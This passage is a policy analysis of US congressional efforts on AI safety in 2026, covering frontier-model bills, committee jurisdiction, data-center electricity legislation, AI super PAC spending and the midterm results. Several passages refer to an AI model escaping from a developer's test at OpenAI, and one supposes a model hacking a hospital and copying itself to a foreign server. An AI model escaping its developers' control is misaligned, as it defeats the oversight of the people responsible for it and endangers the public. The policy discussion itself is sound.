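The signers mentioned the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill but did not insist on either. They wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Leaving the choice open made the letter easier to sign, but also easier for Johnson to refuse, because he had said he would call a vote if there were a solution and the signers had not agreed on one.

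On September 15, Johnson rejected the idea of staying. He pointed to a 273-page report that a bipartisan House task force had published in December 2024, which he said meant Congress would not be "caught flat-footed". Moments later, Shutt reported, he said Congress could not yet turn the report's recommendations into law because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like".

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu had led that task force. By September, Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu had introduced the kill switch bill. Johnson could have said that he disagreed with their bills or that they needed more work, but he would have had a much harder time arguing that nobody had tried to write a law.

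He also said, correctly, that lawmakers lacked the latest information because they did not work in the frontier labs. Waiting would not have given them that information, but a disclosure law might have.

On September 16, the day the House left Washington, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan and her colleague Don Beyer of Virginia publicized a bipartisan appeal to House leaders in Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

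### Why the House left early

House leaders had been changing the schedule for two weeks. "We're not leaving early," the Idaho Republican Mike Simpson said in Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026), published on September 2. The next day, leaders canceled the last two weeks of the session.

According to Roll Call, leaders cancelled the weeks because Trump had just signed a bill to fund the government through December 11, which removed the most urgent deadline, and because members in close races wanted to campaign. Both decisions came before Coxon's post, so the leaders were not trying to avoid a vote on AI when they cancelled. After the warnings, they could have restored those weeks but chose not to.

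Johnson then canceled the votes planned for Thursday, September 17. Shutt noted that if the House had met that day, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, could have forced a vote on impeaching Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Avoiding that vote was a plausible motive for the cancellation, though Shutt did not report that Johnson gave it as his reason.

The lost Thursday probably made no difference to AI safety, because no safety bill was ready for the floor. The two canceled weeks mattered more, because a committee could have used them to hold a markup, and the full House could have voted before the election.

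### The Ratepayer Protection Act

House leaders did bring one bill about AI to a vote that week. The Ratepayer Protection Act concerns the electricity that data centers use and the power plants and transmission lines they need. It passed 417 to 3 on September 16.

The bill would require states to consider a standard that makes the largest power users pay the full cost of the new equipment they require, but states could reject the standard after considering it. Under the standard, a company whose data center needed a new $300 million power plant would pay for the plant instead of sharing the cost with nearby households.

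House Speaker Mike Johnson claimed in *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) that the bill "guarantees" families won't pay for AI infrastructure, but it cannot guarantee that if states can refuse. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, more accurately called the bill "basically a voluntary structure".

The bill was ready for a vote because its sponsors had already got it through committee, the slowest part of the process. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July. The data center industry disliked some late changes, but its objections did not stop the bill.

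Republicans who feared losing their seats also helped the bill. Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* that members in tight races pressed their leaders for a vote and signed on as sponsors in large numbers. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, argued privately that the bill fitted the White House's goals. All the Republicans present voted for it, and three progressive Democrats cast the only votes against it.

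House leaders had earlier refused to commit to a vote (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*), but they changed their minds when enough of their own members wanted one. Santaliz also cited a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, which gave those members a reason to act.

Two days after the committee approved the electricity bill, it received the FRONTIER Act. Guthrie had the same power to schedule a markup for this bill. The FRONTIER Act was more complicated, so a few weeks of work before a markup would have been reasonable. But there was also no large group of nervous Republicans asking for a vote on it, and it would have imposed duties that Trump opposed.

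The House passed the electricity bill with 417 votes, but the Senate did not move quickly. John Thune said that passing it soon would require senators' consent, though he thought a lopsided House vote might help. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the Senate not to pass the bill before the midterms, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026). ClearView also thought the bill would "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making. If the House had passed a safety bill the same week, it would probably have stalled too, since even a bill this popular and undemanding could stall.

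Four days were enough for the House to finish bills that the two chambers had nearly completed. On September 16 it also sent Trump a bill on sanctions against Russia and Iran, according to Johnson's office. The AI safety bills, however, had barely begun the legislative process.

### Too many committees

AI falls under many congressional committees. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and the kill switch bill to a third, while others handle export controls, criminal law, the armed forces and schools. Senator Chris Van Hollen said that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate.

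When the Speaker sends a bill to several committees, each can ask for changes or take time to study it. The Speaker can set deadlines, and committees often agree to let a bill move forward without meeting on it. They usually want something in return, such as a promise that they will keep their authority over the subject.

This division has some benefits. Members who oversee the power grid know what an attack on it could do, and members who oversee the courts know more about liability. But no committee is responsible for the whole problem. If a model escaped from a company's test, hacked a hospital and copied itself to a foreign server, at least three House committees could each claim part of the response.

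Several Democrats, including Lieu, saw a select committee as the remedy. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Senator Gallego proposed that the committee hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections, infrastructure and energy. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a select committee, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

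Gallego's list covers so many subjects that the new committee could easily spend a year on data centers and chatbots for children without discussing AI loss of control. A shorter list would be better if the aim is a law on frontier models.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again on November 19, in his letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, which his office published. He wrote that the committee should have "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI, should complement the existing committees, and would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That last point may appeal to Democrats, but it gives Republicans a reason to suspect that the committee would be part of a campaign.

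Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, replied with a plan for a joint committee of members from both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that he wanted this committee to develop bipartisan legislation and hear from a range of experts, while existing committees kept overseeing the industry. A joint committee could help the two chambers agree on a text early. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and most joint committees can only study a subject and make recommendations.

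He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on science until lawmakers defunded it in 1995. This would address Johnson's complaint about a lack of information better than a new select committee would, because the committee's members would still need someone to explain the incident logs to them.

Schumer, the other candidate, seemed to prefer working through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that he had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the Democrats who would chair them, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. On November 20, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

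### What a select committee could do

A select committee's usefulness depends mostly on whether it can send bills to the floor. Without that power, it can hold hearings and write reports, but its members have to persuade another committee to act, which adds a step to the process they wanted to shorten.

A select committee with that power can work very quickly. The House created one on June 19, 2002, to handle the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. The committee combined recommendations from a dozen existing committees into a single text, and the House passed the bill on July 26, a little over five weeks after creating the committee.

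Creating an AI committee in 2027 would be somewhat harder than this comparison suggests. In 2002 the president had asked for the Department of Homeland Security, and after the September 11 attacks few members were willing to be seen delaying it. An AI committee in 2027 would face a president who opposed new restrictions, and the chairs of existing committees would have to give up some control over a subject that brings them attention and donations.

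A new select committee would also need time to hire staff and might still be looking for office space in January, when a chair who already has a bill and experienced lawyers could hold a markup. The better plan is probably to let existing committees finish their current bills and give a select committee the problems that none of them can handle alone. It could well start with how to respond to an escape like the one described above.

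### The lame-duck session

The time pressure eased considerably after the election. Shutt reported that the House planned to sit for two weeks in November and three in December, with 20 days of voting. On the timetable for an ordinary bill, the House stage takes only nine weekdays, counting the first and last. A committee that started when members returned could have got a bill to the House floor before Thanksgiving.

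Some members had hoped to use this time to pass a frontier safety bill, but neither chamber had done so by early December. The revised FRONTIER Act and the Thune–Klobuchar bill apparently still had no public text, and the lack of an agreed text had become a bigger obstacle than the limited time left.

The elections also gave Democrats a reason to wait, since they would control both chambers in January. They were making the case for AI legislation in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Republicans who preferred lighter rules had more reason to pass something before they lost their majorities, but they would have had to agree on what to pass.

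### The defense bill

The annual defense authorization was the most obvious must-pass bill for sponsors to use. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against the military.

The House Armed Services Committee approved the defense bill for fiscal 2027 in early June after a 14-hour markup, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill endorsed about $1.15 trillion for defense programs, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. The Republican revolt over voter ID then stalled it on the House floor. Must-pass bills can move slowly because groups try to use them to pass unrelated measures.

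Supporters of an AI provision usually need to get it into the House or Senate version of the defense bill before it can reach the final one. The leaders of the two Armed Services committees then negotiate a single text with party leaders. They normally consult the committees responsible for each subject, so a duty on AI developers would probably have needed the approval of Cruz's Commerce Committee. Using the defense bill avoids the wait for floor time, but opponents of the original measure can still object during these negotiations.

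In 2025, the Senate included controls on AI chips in its version of the defense bill. These would have required chipmakers such as Nvidia to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. House Republicans separately considered using the bill to override state AI laws. Negotiators dropped the chip controls in December, and the attempt to override state laws also failed.

The final 2025 defense law required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Provisions like this are much easier to include because they apply to the military and not to private companies. A requirement that the Pentagon buy only models with tested shutdown controls would fit the defense bill well. It would affect any developer that wanted military contracts, but a company could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon.

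The case for including chip controls in the bill is stronger than for most other AI measures, because the controls are meant to keep computing power from China's military. But they would do nothing about an escape like the one at OpenAI.

Congress had another must-pass bill, to fund the government past December 11. Negotiators rushing to prevent a shutdown would have had little time to define loss of control, so the bill was a poor place for a complicated safety law. It would have been better suited to giving the Commerce Department's existing AI testers more money, which requires only a figure and a short instruction.

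### The last possible dates

A committee that announced a markup on Monday, December 7, could still have followed the ordinary timetable. The House would have voted on December 17 and the Senate on December 29, if senators had been willing to work through Christmas.

By then, Trump could have stopped the bill by not signing it. The president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back, and it becomes law if he does neither. But if Congress ends its session before the ten days are up, an unsigned bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. Because the old Congress ended on January 3, Trump could have pocket vetoed a bill that reached him after about December 22. To get the bill to him in time, supporters needed a shortcut through at least one chamber, and every shortcut depended on the agreement they had been unable to reach since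 September.

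## Voters, campaign money and the election result

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Their win changes which AI bills can reach a vote. There is little evidence that AI changed the election result, and almost none that fear of losing control of AI did.

### What voters disliked about AI

A voter could be angry about AI for several unrelated reasons. A data center might raise her electricity bill, a chatbot might take her job, or a model might escape from its developer. If she votes against the data center, Congress doesn't learn whether she wants OpenAI to report escaped agents.

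The clearest evidence is about data centers. In the Gallup poll reporters cited in September, 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their area. On election day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Both results are about local construction, which voters can oppose without having any opinion on frontier models.

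Loss of control also came up late in the campaign. Kight and colleagues noted that until the weekend before Congress returned, much of the AI debate in Senate races was about data centers and their electricity use. Jacob Coxon published his warning eight weeks before the election, when most candidates had long since settled on their main themes.

A few days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quoted Rick Claypool, a researcher at Public Citizen. He thought the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI products that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Claypool may be right about the mood, but he combines three fears, and a legislator would need to know how many people held each one. He was not a neutral observer, because Public Citizen had signed the September letter asking senators for binding safety rules.

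Voters can also support a rule without choosing a candidate because of it. Suppose 80 percent of a district's voters want the government to test frontier models, but only 2 percent choose a candidate for that reason. Their representative can ignore the 80 percent at little risk, particularly if the opposing candidate says she wants testing too.

### The committees and their donors

Most of the AI money in the campaign came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cited.

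The two main networks wanted different laws. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of that money be spent on elections. Still, if Anthropic paid for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit could have more of its other donors' money left for politics.

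Two smaller groups also took part. Alliance for a Better Future was a conservative group that promoted AI. The Guardrails Alliance described itself as workers and activists who wanted stronger regulation.

These amounts come largely from Federal Election Commission filings, which don't always show where the money ended up. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

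Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It evidently spent far less on candidates, because all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on them. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

Most of the money went into primaries, where Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's sources thought the committees had held back because they realized how unpopular AI had become.

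### The primary in New York's 12th District

The networks spent more on Alex Bores's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City than on any other race. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's total for the race was slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. One critic of Leading the Future told Axios that the backlash against the group's spending had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning, and noted that the group had not celebrated his defeat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

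The race shows that the side with more money can lose. The backlash theory is plausible, but Bores also had about $15 million of outside help, and nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had spent nothing on the race.

The result also shows very little about whether voters wanted AI safety rules, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat one supporter of safety rules, and another won. It may have thought the spending worthwhile if other legislators concluded that writing an AI law would lead to heavy spending against them. The first large committee of this kind, the crypto industry's Fairshake, used its money partly to punish candidates who opposed the industry.

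### What a win rate can show

Fairshake's record illustrates how these committees make themselves look powerful. Its spokesman claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

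A committee can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future's three candidates in the March Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina all won. According to Axios, this all but guaranteed them seats in Congress because the districts leaned Republican. The North Carolina candidate was apparently Laurie Buckhout, who lost in November.

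The competitive races are more informative. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the competitive races in which crypto or AI committees had spent money. The table shows the races with money from AI committees, including money they spent in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
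| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
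| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |

Leading the Future paid for the support in South Carolina, which Stan put at $4.8 million, and for Buckhout's primary campaign. Alliance for a Better Future supported the Republicans in Michigan, Maine and Iowa. But Public First, the network that wanted stronger safeguards, provided the money spent for Marques and Ricketts and against Evans.

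The candidate's party explains these results much better than the donors' views on AI do. Republicans backed by AI money lost seven of these eight races, whichever network supported them. The two campaigns against Republicans, in North Carolina and Colorado, both succeeded. Public First won in Colorado but lost in Alabama, so its Colorado victory is not good evidence that voters wanted AI safety.

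The advertisements weaken the connection further, because many had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having fought "against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter persuaded by either ad would not have been voting on frontier models. Each of the two big networks had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so some inconsistency was by design.

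The money may have influenced Congress even though the committees lost competitive races. A member from a safe seat may be grateful for help she didn't need, and she will still have a vote in January. The committees can also frighten members who don't want to be the next target. White argued that the crypto committees got much of their leverage from fear and that their defeats had reduced it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, but it could still spend $20 million in the next primaries.

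OpenAI's president had provided a good deal of the AI money in politics. In October, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this money was clearly not working.

### The size of the Democratic victory

Democrats won their largest House majority in more than 30 years. They reached 260 seats on December 3, when a recount in Minnesota gave Jake Johnson a 317-vote win (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Two Louisiana seats were still undecided, with runoffs due on December 12.

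| Chamber | September 2026 | January 2027, as of December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| House | 218 Republicans, 213 Democrats, 1 independent, 3 vacancies | 260 Democrats, 173 Republicans, 2 undecided |
| Senate | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats | 56 Democrats, 44 Republicans |

The Senate figures count two independents as Democrats.

### Whether AI moved votes

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The best example is probably South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham had received more AI money than any other candidate in a competitive general election race, so the nickname linked her to both data centers and the people paying for them.

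But Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where Democrats had not won one for decades. A swing that large could have defeated Graham even if data centers had not been an issue. Commander described Republicans blaming their losses on the war in Iran and the cost of living, but did not mention AI. Trump partly accepted that the war was a reason.

AI may have influenced some voters who cited the cost of living, which includes electricity bills. A family that blamed a data center for its bill and voted Democratic may have told a pollster that it voted because of prices. This effect is difficult to separate from the other reasons Republicans were unpopular. The House's 417–3 vote for the Ratepayer Protection Act also made the issue harder to use against sitting members, since nearly all of them could say they had voted to protect families from these costs.

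A careful test of whether fights over data centers hurt Republicans would compare their results in similar districts with and without such a fight. Even a clear result would not show whether concern about loss of control affected votes. The evidence for that is weaker still, since no candidate in these races is known to have won or lost because of the issue.

In a November 19 letter published by his office, Senator John Hickenlooper told his fellow Democrats that they had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election. He listed AI safety as one of three priorities, along with affordability and accountability. Democrats who believe that voters expect AI laws have a reason to write them, whether or not that belief is correct.

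### The incoming chairs

The majority party chairs every standing committee, and the job normally goes to its most senior member on the committee. That puts Maria Cantwell in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and would probably handle any successor to the Thune–Klobuchar bill.

Cantwell taking over from Cruz is likely to be the most important personnel change for frontier AI. She wanted much stricter federal rules than he did, and from January she will be able to schedule a markup herself.

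Josh Hawley will lose control of the subcommittee that held the "Rogue AI" hearing. Andy Kim, its senior Democrat, could take over as chair. Kim had worried that many AI incidents might never become public, and that would be a natural subject for his first hearing.

In the House, Brett Guthrie will lose the chairmanship of the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the FRONTIER Act had been pending since July. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to replace Mike Johnson as Speaker, and his leadership team includes Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill. Democrats will hold 260 seats, so they can pass a bill without Republican votes even if 42 Democrats vote against it.

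### Schumer against Van Hollen

Senate Democrats also had to choose a majority leader, who decides which bills reach the floor. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer and made AI regulation central to his campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026).

Van Hollen promised "enforceable guardrails today" and a longer-term framework later. He wanted to require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, Giella reported. Both measures could apply to a model that escapes from a test.

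The rest of his plan was much broader, covering the cost of data centers, export controls and more openness about how AI companies raise money. He also recommended the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill about competition among large technology platforms that has little to do with loss of control. A leader who tried to pass all of this at once could easily spend months on the parts with the most lobbyists.

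Schumer won on December 1. The private vote was 38 to 12, according to Senate sources cited in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). Those votes total 50, so some of the 56 members apparently did not vote.

Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda too, so this was not a defeat for AI regulation. Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts did not mention AI when they announced that they had voted for Van Hollen. Welch talked about the need for change, affordability and opposing the Trump administration.

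The choice mainly affects how the bills are drafted. Schumer preferred to work through the existing committees, which gives Cantwell a larger role than a new joint committee would. He had not said publicly which bill would go first or how strict it would be.

### Finding four Republican senators

Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on an AI bill in the Senate, even if all 56 of their own members agree. Republicans needed at least seven votes from the other side in 2026 and could not get them. Democrats need fewer, but they may still struggle to get them.

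Hawley, John Kennedy, Todd Young and John Thune are possible supporters, because each had pushed for some action on AI risks. Getting all four to support one text is difficult, since Hawley and Cantwell wanted federal agencies to have more power over developers than Thune did.

A compromise might attract more Republicans than it needs. Few senators are in the ideological center, so a bill that has moved far enough to win four Republicans may win a dozen or more. The political scientist Sarah Binder made this point about legislation in general to Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*.

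A reporting requirement would lose some Democratic votes. Several of the new senators come from states that usually elect Republicans and may worry about being blamed for slowing down an industry. Bernie Sanders and others want much more than a reporting requirement. Democrats can lose five of their senators' votes and still have a simple majority, but for every Democrat who votes against ending debate, they need another Republican to vote for it.

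The victory may also have made the Senate more likely to spend its limited time on data centers. Members who heard about electricity costs throughout the campaign could decide to start with that issue, and a bill on who pays for power plants is much easier to explain at a town meeting than one on independent evaluators.

### Trump's veto

If all members vote, Democrats would need votes from 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House to override a veto. The House number would fall to 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs.

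Binder's estimate suggests that the Senate could override a veto, although she was not talking about vetoes. A bill with all 56 Democrats and a dozen Republicans would have 68 votes there, one more than an override needs. The House would be harder. Supporters would need about 30 Republicans, ten times the number who sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, and those members would be voting directly against a president of their own party.

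Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the president to Congress. An AI bill could return some of that power by limiting the authority that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Republicans who distrust federal agencies might find such a bill easier to defend than one that only adds duties for companies.

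Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement for some tax and spending measures by using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but Trump could still veto them. He could also veto any bill they passed by abolishing the filibuster, which Binder doubted they would do.

### What Democrats can do alone

The Senate majority can reject or delay Trump's nominees without the House. Democrats could, for example, hold up Commerce Department appointments until the administration published its framework for testing frontier models. But that would use a lot of leverage to get a document, and the delay could leave the department short of the officials Democrats want regulating AI.

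Investigations are likely to start sooner. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs program at George Washington University, expected the new majority to have its most immediate effect through them, because he saw little room for bipartisan laws. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony without the president's approval.

In January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to seek subpoenas for the answers that OpenAI was not required to give in August and the testimony that Altman declined to give in September. Subpoenas may be more useful on loss of control than on most subjects, because the companies hold so much of the evidence.
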